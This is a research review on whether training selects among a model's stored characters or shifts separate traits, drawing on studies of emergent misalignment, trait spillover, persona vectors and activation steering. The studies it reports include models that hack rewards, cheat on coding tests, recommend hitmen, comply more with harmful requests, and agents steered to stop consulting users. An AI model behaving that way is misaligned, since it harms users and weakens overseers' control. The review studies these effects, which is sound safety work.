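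How far a behaviour spreads seems to depend on which character the model is playing when it learns the behaviour. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers taught models bad behaviours under prompts for personas, such as a playful mentor or a competitor, and measured how well each behaviour stayed confined to its persona. In some cases, they first used 8,000 ordinary web texts to train the model to respond under the persona's prompt as it would by default. This made the bad behaviours spread more widely in all nine conditions. For reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, the measure of confinement fell from 18.5 points to about zero for the mentor and from 34.6 to 2.0 for the competitor.

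That result is hard to explain if the model stores each behaviour as an independent disposition, because the first stage of training involved no bad behaviour. It fits a version of selection in which characters overlap, so that training one also changes those that resemble it. But the effects of training could also spread through similar activations without the network representing any particular character.

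### Worse characters or worse acting?

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful training also damages a model's general ability to play characters. They had four models answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different people, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and asked each question ten times. They tested each model in its original form, after training on insecure code, and after training on secure code.

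Fine-tuning on insecure code made the answers more extreme. GPT-4o chose an end of the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. A character's answers also became less repeatable. The measure of stability fell by an average of 75% across the four models after insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after secure code, so much of the instability came from fine-tuning in general. The clearer difference was in how far the answers moved. After secure code, an answer that varied usually moved by one point on the scale, while after insecure code it often moved by two or more.

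The most direct challenge to the idea that training selects a villain character comes from the questionnaire answered without an assigned character. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low scores to care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code gave fairly high scores to every moral value, including those two, so their self-descriptions didn't match the villains that Costa and Vicente tried, even though the models had recommended hitmen.

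This result has other possible explanations. A manipulative character might claim to care about fairness, and high answers to every question could come from a habit of agreeing, which Meyer and colleagues found to be common in models. Self-descriptions also failed to match behaviour in Contreras's study, where no one had trained the models to be harmful. The result is therefore good evidence that training did not simply swap one recognisable character for another, but weaker evidence about what replaced the original character.

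Costa and Vicente also looked inside one of the Qwen models when it was about to play each of 1,000 characters. After training on insecure code, differences between the characters were concentrated in fewer directions. At the last layer, the effective number of dimensions was 10.5% lower than in the original model, a fall about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two kinds of training was only about half a percentage point. If this reflects damage to the model's range of characters, the damage seems to be mostly near the output.

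If a model gives extreme answers for every character, the characters will tend to look further apart, which can strengthen the correlations between traits. A researcher might then conclude that training had linked the traits when it had only made the portrayals more extreme.

### Would a general direction towards harm be enough?

Betley and colleagues consider the possibility that the same features inside a network drive many kinds of harmful behaviour. This could explain why the behaviour spreads without assuming that the model adopts a character. In the simplest version, a single direction in the network runs from harmless to harmful. Training on flaws the user didn't request would move the model towards the harmful end, and it would then also suggest hitmen and bank robberies. Training on requested flaws wouldn't move it, because they harm nobody. If the training prompt already asked for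 malice, training would have less to change.

Such a direction is also hard to distinguish from a choice between a good character and a bad one, because both can produce the same correlations. It most clearly fails to explain the cases where the training was harmless, especially the bird names. It also can't explain why illegal advice and factual errors respond to different features.

Earlier work had found that models trained on different harmful datasets changed in almost the same direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for advice datasets in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of .77, where 1 means identical. But the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −.04, so they were almost unrelated.

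They then removed a direction from the activations of a model trained on bad medical advice, which had given misaligned answers 4.5% of the time before the change. Removing the model's own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. If both datasets had moved the model along one general direction, either removal should have helped. The result counts equally against the idea that both datasets select the same villain.

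Li and colleagues prefer to explain emergent misalignment by how similar a prompt is to the training data. For 822 prompts from real chats, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates the correlation for single prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in small groups and reported the layer that worked best. Rewriting the training data in another format, for example turning advice into code, cut misalignment by about half.

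They also argue that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from playing an evil character. In four models trained on insecure code, distance and harm correlated at an average of −.75. When the researchers told the original models to be evil, the average was −.08. But the correlation was .69 in one of those models and −.66 in another, and the latter matches what fine-tuning did to the same model. These results therefore don't justify the claim that the difference is fundamental.

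Distance from the training data predicts which prompts will bring out bad answers, but it also doesn't explain why a model fine-tuned only on faulty code would recommend hitmen. A model that only applied its training to similar prompts might have become careless or wrong instead. The model must also associate planting flaws with other forms of malice, and it could plausibly have learned that association from characters in text. A reasonable explanation combining both ideas is that the training teaches the model to play a harmful character, or to act on a group of harmful dispositions, mainly in contexts that resemble the training.

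According to Li and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. Tan and colleagues suggest that models may generalise broadly because doing so is a more stable solution. Their inoculated models show that a mostly narrow result is possible, so the habit can be separated from the malice, at least in large part. But ordinary training changes both unless someone takes steps to prevent it. A choice of character would create this link, but so would any internal feature that several harmful behaviours share.

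The published rates of misaligned answers don't distinguish a model that sometimes plays a malicious character from one with a fixed tendency towards harm, because they count answers one at a time. Researchers haven't yet tried comparing pairs of answers, which could help. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to each of two unrelated questions 20% of the time. If it plays a consistently malicious character in a fifth of its conversations, both answers from one conversation should be misaligned 20% of the time. If it has a fixed tendency towards harm and each answer is a separate draw, both should be misaligned only 4% of the time. Researchers could test this by giving the model two copies of the same long opening and asking one question in each.

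## When one trait is raised on purpose, how far do the others move?

Researchers studying emergent misalignment train a model in one bad behaviour and look for others. Hunter and colleagues instead raised 24 traits, both good and bad, one at a time and measured all 24 after each change. If the traits were separate dispositions, the other 23 would stay the same, but if the scores reflected a choice from a small set of characters, the others would move too.

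The traits include honesty-humility, agreeableness, caring about the user, narcissism, spitefulness, power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests. The researchers used the chat model Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They had four ways of raising a trait:

- a system prompt that asked for it
- eight example answers that showed it, placed in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 such answers
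- reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and the judge's score for the trait was the reward

Only Qwen3.5-9B went through all four. The researchers made 240 attempts to raise a trait, each made once, and discarded 24 that barely moved the target. The discarded attempts include fine-tuning for agreeableness and for care for the user, which raised neither trait in either chat model, perhaps because both were already near the top of the scale. The study therefore can't show how fine-tuning an assistant for warmth affects its honesty.

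If the tests for two traits overlapped, they could create spillover by themselves. To prevent this, the researchers wrote a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to each question, then scored both answers on every other trait. They replaced or rewrote a question if its two answers differed strongly on more than one other trait, so a question could still overlap with one. The filter may also have removed situations in which two traits really do go together, which would make the measured spillover smaller than in ordinary use.

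### The target moves most

The judge gives each answer a score *s* from 0 to 100, which Hunter and colleagues convert to a logit:

logit = ln((*s* + 0.5) / (100.5 − *s*))

This stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 99 counts almost as much as a rise from 50 to 90. If A is the target and B is another trait, the spillover from A to B is:

S(A → B) = (average logit for B after raising A − average logit for B before) / σ

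Here σ is the standard deviation of B's logits across the test questions and the versions of the model. A spillover of 1 means B rose by one standard deviation.

The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target trait (a median ratio of .27, ignoring direction). This figure covers 237 successful runs, including 21 that lowered a trait instead of raising it. The other traits moved as far on average as the target in only three runs.

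If a model could play only the decent and crooked characters from the earlier example, playing the decent one every time would raise honesty by 0.95 standard deviations, warmth by 0.89 and caution by 0.71, whichever trait was the target. The actual results are very different, so they count strongly against a choice between two characters. They are compatible with a large library of characters, many of which share the target trait but differ in other ways.

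The true spillover is probably less than a quarter. The average ignores direction, so it counts random movement as spillover, and without repeated runs nobody can subtract that noise. But noise doesn't explain all of the movement, because the other traits tended to move further when the target trait moved further (rank correlation of .45).

### The method matters more than the model

Under strict selection, a prompt and fine-tuning that lead to the same character should produce the same spillover. Hunter and colleagues compared the patterns of spillover by rank correlation:

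| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| System prompts, across models | .83 |
| Fine-tuning, across models | .71 |
| Reinforcement learning, across models | .63 |
| Examples in the prompt, across models | .54 |
| Fine-tuning and system prompts, same model | .58 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, same model | .42 |

To predict how fine-tuning a model for narcissism will change its other traits, it is therefore better to look at other models fine-tuned for narcissism than at the same model prompted to be narcissistic.

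Noise is unlikely to fully explain these low correlations. The correlation between two noisy measures can be no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the agreement across models is a rough guide to reliability, that limit is about .77 for fine-tuning with system prompts and about .67 for fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Both actual correlations are well below these limits.

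Hunter and colleagues count this result against the persona selection model. A defender would say that the two training methods selected different narcissistic characters, and the study's design makes that plausible. Marks and colleagues hold that the character selected depends on everything in the training answers, not only on the trait they were meant to show. When trained on example answers, all three models learned from the same set, most of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote. In reinforcement learning, each model learned from its own answers.

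The results therefore neither refute nor support selection, because the theory could not predict how different the narcissists would be. The data are public, so researchers could test this defence on traits set aside for that purpose.

In the base model, examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on examples shifted the other traits in similar ways, with a correlation of .67. This fits selection well, since both methods would supply the same kind of evidence about who is speaking. In the chat model made from that base model, the correlation was only .16, perhaps because eight examples in a prompt are not enough to displace a well-established Assistant character. Those examples failed to raise six of the 24 traits in the chat model, compared with two in the base model.

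### Do the traits move together as they do in people?

If models learned their characters from text about people, the way traits correlate in people should help predict spillover in models. Hunter and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a summary of research on these correlations and had it use this to forecast the spillover for every pair of traits. The forecasts correlated at .32 with the spillover from fine-tuning, and at .41 for the pairs with the strongest human evidence.

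The forecast was more accurate for some traits than others. Its correlations with the measured spillover were between .49 and .71 for narcissism, power-seeking and two other traits, but −.14 for self-preservation, which has no close human equivalent. The forecast also missed some large effects. Fine-tuning for certainty lowered agreeableness by 2.2 standard deviations, when almost no change was forecast. The model may have become a more disagreeable character, or overconfident answers may just sound disagreeable to a judge.

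A correlation of .32 is modest support for selection. It is hard to say how much higher it should be, because characters in text don't have exactly the traits of real people, and Claude may have summarised the human research badly. Claude's forecasts were about as accurate when it could choose its own method (about .35). Telling it to assume that training moves the Assistant along a few trait directions learned in pre-training did not clearly improve its forecasts of spillover.

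The factor analysis gave a similar result. One factor covered kindness, another covered honesty and cooperation, and a third combined narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking, flattery and claims to be superintelligent. The three factors matched closely across models (.92 or better). Chance can't explain this, since shuffled data rarely exceeded .58. But the models shared prompts and example answers, which may explain some of the match.

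### Does spillover work in both directions?

If training shifts probability between existing characters, a link between two traits should work both ways. Hunter and colleagues tested this by using the effect of raising trait B on trait A to predict the effect of raising A on B. The predictions correlated with the results at .56 for reinforcement learning, but only .18 for fine-tuning.

The two methods differ because reinforcement learning makes the model's own high-scoring answers more likely, so other traits change according to their covariance with the target trait. That covariance is the same whichever of the two traits is the target. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to copy answers from elsewhere. Answers written to show honesty may also be modest, while those written to show narcissism may be perfectly honest, so the effects of raising each trait on the other need not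 match. The reinforcement learning result therefore suggests that training reweighted things the model already did, which could be whole characters or just individual answers.

How much two traits move together can depend on which one is trained. Fine-tuning for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while fine-tuning for narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. Fine-tuning for spite raised power-seeking by 0.43, while fine-tuning for power-seeking raised spite by 0.12.

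Even under strict selection, raising one trait can move a second trait more than raising the second moves the first. Suppose that 5% of characters are both spiteful and power-seeking, 15% are only power-seeking, and 80% are neither. If training leaves only the spiteful characters, all of them seek power, and that trait rises by 2.0 standard deviations. If training leaves only the power-seeking characters, the spiteful share rises from 5% to 25%, or 0.9 standard deviations. The underlying link is the same in both directions, because the other trait moves 46% as far as the targeted one, measured in standard deviations.

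A fairer test would divide each effect by the change in its target. This might explain the result for spite, but probably not the result for honesty, where one effect is about seven times the other.

### Drift, the change that happens whatever the target

Some traits change in much the same way whichever trait the researchers are trying to raise. Hunter and colleagues call this drift, and estimate it for each trait by averaging how much that trait changes when each of the others is the target. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average fine-tuning run lowered care for the user by 0.99, raised claims of sentience by 0.72 and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56.

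Drift, the average change in a trait across fine-tuning runs, predicts spillover surprisingly well. The researchers used it to forecast each run, leaving that run out of the average. The forecasts correlated at .58 with the actual spillover, even though they ignored which trait was being targeted. Forecasts based on prompting the same model for the same trait had the same correlation. Much of what looks like a link between two particular traits may therefore be a general effect of fine-tuning.

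But the average depends on which traits the researchers targeted, and many of those were undesirable. Part of the drift may be an effect common to training for narcissism, spite and power-seeking. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of each model on answers meant to show no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, care for the user fell by 0.34, while claims of sentience and compliance with harmful requests each rose by 0.15. These changes matched the direction of the drift but were much smaller. Across the models, the changes from neutral training predicted spillover at .34.

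Further training moved Qwen3.5-9B's trait scores back towards those of its base model. Across the 24 traits, this drift correlated at .88 with the difference between the base model and the chat model, or .72 after allowing for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. Selection explains this easily, because training on text that the Assistant would not have written makes the Assistant less probable, and other characters from pre-training take its place. But if post-training had added traits such as care and caution as separate dispositions, further training could also weaken several of them at once.

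In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on ordinary, neutral answers from three other models. Its traits moved towards those of Qwen3-8B when that model had written the answers (a correlation of .90), and towards those of GPT-4.1-mini when that model had (.71). With answers from a Nemotron model, the correlation was .38, no better than chance. The Llama model may have inferred what sort of author wrote the answers, or copied habits of style that affect several trait scores.

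Researchers can easily mistake drift for a common factor. Suppose two traits are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. A researcher compares ten versions of a model with no further training to ten whose fine-tuning lowered both traits by 2. Across all 20, the traits should correlate at about .50, because the fine-tuned versions are low on both. This correlation could look like a general disposition, or like a choice between a good character and a bad one.

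Hunter and colleagues guarded against this drift in their factor analysis by subtracting each method's average change, though some could remain if the drift varied in strength between runs. The same subtraction would improve the comparison between methods, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning might differ mainly in their drift.

Drift also affects how to interpret one of the study's most worrying results. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 0.84 across the three models and punitiveness by 0.62. It also lowered both agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52. Cooperative people tend to be kind, so we would expect the opposite based on human psychology. If the training produced an assistant that goes along with anything, that would explain the compliance but not the drop in care for the user.

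In Qwen3.5-9B, however, the average fine-tuning run raised compliance by 0.56 and lowered care by 0.99. If the other two models drift by similar amounts, about two-thirds of the extra compliance came from fine-tuning in general, and cooperation training reduced care less than most training did. The result is weak evidence that cooperation and compliance belong to the same character. Developers still have reason to worry, because the model became more likely to help with harm while being trained on an apparently harmless trait.

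### How far does the study support selection?

Hunter and colleagues call the persona selection model "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive". The evidence supports "far from exhaustive" well, but "directionally correct" rests on the partial resemblance to human personality, which separate but linked dispositions could also produce.

Perhaps the most serious limitation is that the example answers never show one trait alone. If the answers written to show narcissism are also flattering, a model with completely separate dispositions could learn both traits from them, and the researchers would record the flattery as spillover from narcissism. They had already scored the example answers on every trait when removing overlapping questions, so they could check how much of the spillover those scores predict. Repeating the runs would also help, since results may vary by chance.

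### Does a trained habit belong to the model or to a character?

Training the Assistant to be more cooperative may or may not make the model's other characters more cooperative too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from ChatGPT, which once offered users a "Nerdy" personality. A reward meant to encourage this personality also favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy system prompt, but mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it.

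The Nerdy personality still accounted for 66.7% of goblin mentions but only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Character selection could explain both this concentration and the rise in mentions without the Nerdy prompt. If a similar nerdy character appeared in, say, 1% of responses without the prompt, doubling its use of the word would double mentions in both settings. A general rise in the probability of the word "goblin" would have the same effect. OpenAI adds that later training on the model's own outputs may have spread the habit further.

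*The Persona Hierarchy Model* tests this more systematically with 120 fine-tuned models. The researchers trained two small models in four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong answers and cheating on coding tests. Each fine-tuned model learned one habit under one of 15 system prompts. The researchers then measured how closely the habit stayed tied to its prompt:

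narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

If a model mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 55% elsewhere, the narrowness is 5 points and the habit belongs to nearly all of its characters. If the rate elsewhere is 2%, the narrowness is 58 points and the habit belongs mostly to one character.

The researchers propose that the Assistant influences every other character a chat model plays. If so, a habit learned by the Assistant, or by a character close to it, should spread widely. Before any fine-tuning, they measured closeness by comparing the model's average activations under each prompt with those under no system prompt. The further a prompt was from this default, the less the habit learned under it spread, with an average correlation of .72 in Qwen3-4B and .59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

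To locate these habits in the models, they also replaced a fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the original model's. Narrow habits depended more on activations at the system prompt, while broad habits depended more on those at the marker that opens the Assistant's reply. That marker is present whichever character the model is playing.

The distance might measure how unusual a prompt is rather than how different a character is. Some of the prompts describe a character, such as an angel or a competitive individual, but one is an instruction to keep reasoning short. The researchers also warn that distance can be used to predict only which prompts will produce narrower habits, not exactly how far a habit will spread.

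The training method can also affect how many of a model's characters pick up a habit. Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and did so in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty for changing how the model responded without a system prompt. This time the model mentioned goblins in 61% of answers under the training prompt and 4.5% under others. The same habit can appear in most of a model's characters or in very few, and a trait score taken under one prompt doesn't show which.

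### Habits that follow a kind of character

*Story Imprinting* (2026) links habits to characters more directly. It fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people asking for help. In one version, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters started talking about crows. Another version swapped the two subjects. After training, the Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of ordinary chats and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive, it showed the dismissive characters' habit more often instead.

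The model had therefore learned both habits and tied each to a kind of character. This supports the idea that character affects which traits appear, but it doesn't fit a strict version in which training only chooses among characters from pre-training. Hardly anyone in the pre-training text can have responded to "don't" by talking about bees, so training seems to have given a new habit to an existing kind of character. The researchers add that stories about other people are not direct evidence about the Assistant.

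Resemblance also had a gradual effect. In another experiment, the rival character was sarcastic, ended replies in French and answered in lists. As system prompts gave the Assistant more of these features, it generally showed more of the rival's habit and less of the ordinary helpful character's. The average rates don't show whether the Assistant was blending the two characters or the model was playing the rival in a growing share of conversations.

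A new habit can also leave most of the character intact. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them, a helpful character responded to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The Assistant later gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. If the training had made a kind character generally malicious, polite users should have been affected too.

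### Does a trait spread from one subject to another?

A trait might also apply to some subjects and not others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, such as medicine, then tested them on others, such as home repairs. Let *p* be the share of answers that show the trait in the training subject and *q* the share in a new one. The results for each pair of subjects followed approximately the same line across models and training settings:

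Φ⁻¹(*q*) = α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If α is −1 and β is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions will give them to 16% of repair questions. If the medical share is 84%, the repair share will be 31%.

The line fitted well, with an R² (1 is a perfect fit) of at least .9 for 14 pairs of subjects. It was less reliable for predicting a model left out of the fit, with a median R² of .94 for sycophancy and .67 for unsafe advice.

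Sycophancy appeared at almost the same rate in new subjects as in the training subject, so it behaved like a trait of the whole Assistant. Unsafe advice spread less to new subjects, and Mukherjee and colleagues confined it further by fine-tuning only the last three layers. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly raised or lowered the rates in the training subject and in new subjects together.

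A single continuous tendency could produce such a line. Suppose an answer is unsafe whenever the tendency plus some normally distributed noise exceeds a threshold, and the threshold is higher for repairs than for medicine. As training strengthens the tendency, the two converted rates rise along a straight line. A choice between two characters would instead give a straight line in the original percentages.

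The difference between a mix of two characters and a continuous tendency is small enough to miss. If a harmful character gives unsafe answers to 95% of medical questions and 60% of repair questions, and a harmless one gives none, then 32% of the model's repair answers will be unsafe when 50% of its medical answers are. A bell-curve line that agrees with this mix at medical rates of 10% and 90% would predict 25%. The good fit is therefore weak evidence for a continuous tendency, but fitting both kinds of line to the same data could give a clearer answer.

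Mukherjee and colleagues follow one trait across subjects, so their results don't show whether unsafe advice comes with dishonesty or coldness. The same method could be used to plot models' honesty against their warmth. The two traits would be hard to separate by training if the models stayed on one line under every training setting. But if some settings moved models well off the line, as fine-tuning only the last layers did for unsafe advice, developers could use those settings to change one trait more than the other.

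## Can one trait be changed inside a model while the others stay put?

Fine-tuning is an imprecise way to test whether traits are separable, because even training only three layers changes many parameters at once. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations without changing the parameters, so researchers know exactly what they changed, even if they don't know exactly what effects it has. To choose a direction, they need some idea of how activations differ between traits and between characters.

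### Maps of characters and traits

Most studies find a trait's direction much as Geng and colleagues did, by subtracting the average activations for one end of the trait from those for the other. Lu and colleagues adapted this method to the 275 roles they prompted models to play. For each role, they computed one average of the activations over answers in which the model fully took on the role and another over answers in which it only partly did. They dropped any set with fewer than ten answers, which left 377 to 463 role vectors in each of three models.

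Each role vector is a list of thousands of numbers. Principal component analysis summarises such lists by finding the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. Each direction, or component, accounts for a share of the total variance. If roles differed only in how formal and how cheerful they were, two components would account for all the variance. If 400 role vectors were equally long and perpendicular to one another, it would take 280 components to account for 70% of it.

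In the three models, 4 to 19 components were enough. The first component was nearly the same in each model, with bards, ghosts and other colourful figures at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The later components differed more between models. In Qwen and Llama, for instance, the second ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals, but in Gemma it ran from informal to systematic roles.

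The default Assistant lay almost at one end of the first component and much closer to the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the "Assistant Axis" as the Assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors. A model's position on this axis measures how far it is from its default character.

The base version of Gemma had nearly the same components as the chat version, which suggests that the main differences between characters come from pre-training. However, Lu and colleagues gave the base model answers that the chat model had written. Two networks given the same pirate's speech would probably both represent it as piratical, so some of the similarity may come from the shared text.

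A repeat of the analysis used 240 traits in place of roles. The main component ran from traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm to traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter. This resembles a general factor, and moving a model along it would change many traits at once.

Geng and colleagues found two large components among their 385 trait directions. The first accounted for 37% of the variance and concerned competence, with scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant and diligent–lazy. The second accounted for 22% and concerned warmth, with scales such as friendly–unfriendly and forgiving–vengeful. No other component reached 10%. Psychologists had found the same two dimensions in 1968, when they asked people which trait words were similar.

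The size of the second component is informative because it would have been small if the model represented characters only as good or bad. The separation of competence and warmth is not informative, since principal components are always perpendicular. Synonyms explain little of the match with human ratings. When Geng and colleagues left out pairs of scales from groups that raters treated as almost interchangeable, the correlation between the human and model structures fell only from .77 to .71.

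### Few dimensions, two explanations

Like correlations between scores, a small number of dimensions is consistent with both separate dispositions and a choice of character. A choice among five broad kinds of character would give at most four dimensions, but four continuous traits that vary separately would also give four.

If the network stored each character as a pattern unrelated to the others, Lu and colleagues would have needed hundreds of components to map them. Characters must therefore share parts, but those parts could be traits or broad character types.

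An important difference can also account for little of the variance. Nineteen components cover 70% of the variance, but the difference between an honest and a dishonest consultant could lie in the other 30%. The two consultants might differ only when one of them has made a mistake, whereas a ghost and a consultant differ in almost every sentence.

Having few dimensions limits how separate the directions can be. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts that a model must represent in two dimensions. At most two of the directions can be perpendicular, so adding one concept adds or removes some of another. If 240 trait directions lie mostly within about a dozen dimensions, many of them must overlap.

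The relations between personality directions also seem to survive harmful training. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues found them highly stable when comparing models before and after the kind of fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment. Directions taken from the original model could also control misalignment in the fine-tuned one. These results fit the view that training moves a model among existing characters, as the toxic persona feature also suggested. They fit separate dispositions equally well, since training could change how strongly a model shows several traits without changing how it represents them.

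### Steering along the Assistant Axis

To steer a model, a researcher replaces the activations *h* at some layer with

*h* + α*v*

where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model the other way. If α is too large, the output turns into nonsense.

Lu and colleagues first used system prompts to give models ordinary professional roles, then steered them away from the Assistant persona. When told to be a debugger, Qwen still gave its name as Qwen without steering, but with steering it answered as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

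Steering models towards the Assistant made them less harmful. Without steering, prompts that assigned a character likely to comply with harmful requests succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. Llama suggested vandalism and cyberattacks when told to be an eco-extremist, but with steering it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

In the Gemma and Llama base models, the same direction changed how an unnamed speaker described itself. The speaker mentioned agreeable traits such as kindness more often in both models, extraverted and neurotic traits less often in Gemma, and openness less often in Llama. One direction thus moved several traits, as character selection predicts. But Lu and colleagues built that direction from the difference between the Assistant and hundreds of other characters, so a change in only one trait would have been surprising.

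Distance from the Assistant also only roughly predicts how a character will behave. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from it, but the demon prompts led to more harmful answers. Across 2,750 opening exchanges with Qwen, position on the axis correlated only moderately with how often the next answer was harmful.

Another of their results fits poorly with the strict version of selection, in which a character lasts for a whole conversation. In simulated conversations, models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with coding but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own nature. The latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position, and Lu and colleagues concluded that this message matters more than the model's previous position. The two influences are hard to separate completely because users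 respond to earlier replies, but a character may be much less settled than the strict version assumes.

Activation capping, a gentler intervention, acts only when the model's reading on the axis falls below a threshold, and then adds just enough of the direction to bring the reading back up to it. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. Harmfulness can therefore change while skills stay much the same. The tests did not cover traits such as bluntness or curiosity, which may have changed too.

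### Steering one trait at a time

To test whether traits are separable, researchers need directions built from single traits. Chen and colleagues introduced a widely used method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), which Feng, Zhao and colleagues describe in *PERSONA* (2026). Given a description of a trait, a strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts, forty questions and a scoring guide. In each pair, one prompt is meant to bring the trait out and the other to suppress it. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the difference between its average activations under each kind is the persona vector. Researchers use the other questions to test whether adding the vector changes the trait.

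Many studies change one trait without checking whether the others change too. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), for example, steered the Big Five traits one at a time and left the effects on the other four to future work.

In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) measured how steering one trait affected the others in 13 models. They built each trait's steering direction from 500 short statements expressing the trait and 500 expressing its opposite. They found the strongest steering that still produced fluent text, then tested ten strengths from zero up to that point. At each strength, they scored all five traits from the model's answers to open questions about everyday situations.

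The target trait usually changed in proportion to the strength of steering. A straight line fitted 96% of the target trends at least roughly, compared with 56% of the trends for other traits. The researchers report that steering affected the target most but also changed the other traits.

Blas and colleagues describe their "leakage" measure as the movement of the other traits per unit of steering, but they calculate it from correlations across the steering strengths, so it doesn't show how far those traits moved. Leakage was 0.4 in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters. A trait that rose steadily by only a tenth of a point would correlate almost perfectly with a target that rose by three points. The target also correlates perfectly with itself, so it would score highest on this measure however the other traits moved.

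The direction of movement is more useful. In people, agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. Blas and colleagues checked four pairs of traits in each model:

| Pair | Pattern in people | Models that matched, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Same direction | 10 |
| Agreeableness and neuroticism | Opposite directions | 9 |
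| Extraversion and openness | Same direction | 4 |
| Conscientiousness and neuroticism | Opposite directions | 1 |

That makes 24 matches out of 52, or 46%. No model matched on all four pairs. A match required the right sign in all four cases, steering each trait up and down, which would happen only about 6% of the time if the signs were random and independent. The models therefore show part of the human pattern, as they did when Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned them.

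In one demonstration, Blas and colleagues asked a Llama model for an essay about the film *Finding Nemo* and added a direction for sadism partway through. The essay then described Nemo's gentle father as someone who enjoys his son's anguish. The steering changed how the essay portrayed a character, but it isn't clear that it changed the model's own disposition. The direction may represent the idea of sadism in general, in which case steering can raise a judge's score without making the model more sadistic.

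### Five vectors and one tendency

Traits can also move together in an agent, a model that uses tools to complete tasks. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) made steering vectors for five traits of a Qwen model and tested them in 50 scenarios. The model could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user.

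The table shows the effect of each vector in standard deviations. "Autonomy" means that the model asked the user nothing:

| Vector | Effect on autonomy | Effect on number of other tool calls | Effect on its own trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | −0.52 |

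Every vector made the model ask fewer questions, including the deference vector, which made the model less deferential. Yap concludes that the five traits mostly reduce to one tendency to act independently instead of asking the user.

Part of this common tendency comes from the scoring. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the model asked no questions and as deferential if it asked any, so one measure always falls as the other rises. Runs in which the model used no tools also counted as autonomous, and these made up 38% of runs without steering and up to 70% with the risk vector. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on autonomy but barely increased the number of other tool calls, so they may have stopped the model from asking without making it more willing to act.

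Yap points out that the tool-use and risk measures were calculated separately from autonomy. That is a fair defence for tool use, which rose clearly with three of the five vectors. It is weaker for risk, which Yap measured as the share of all tool calls that ran code or wrote files. Questions count as tool calls, so asking fewer of them can raise that share.

The vectors also had different effects: 48% of tool calls ran code with the autonomy vector, while 88% were web searches with the tool-use vector. A single tendency to act could not produce that difference. The evidence suggests that both vectors affect a common decision about whether to ask, but have some separate influence over what the model does instead.

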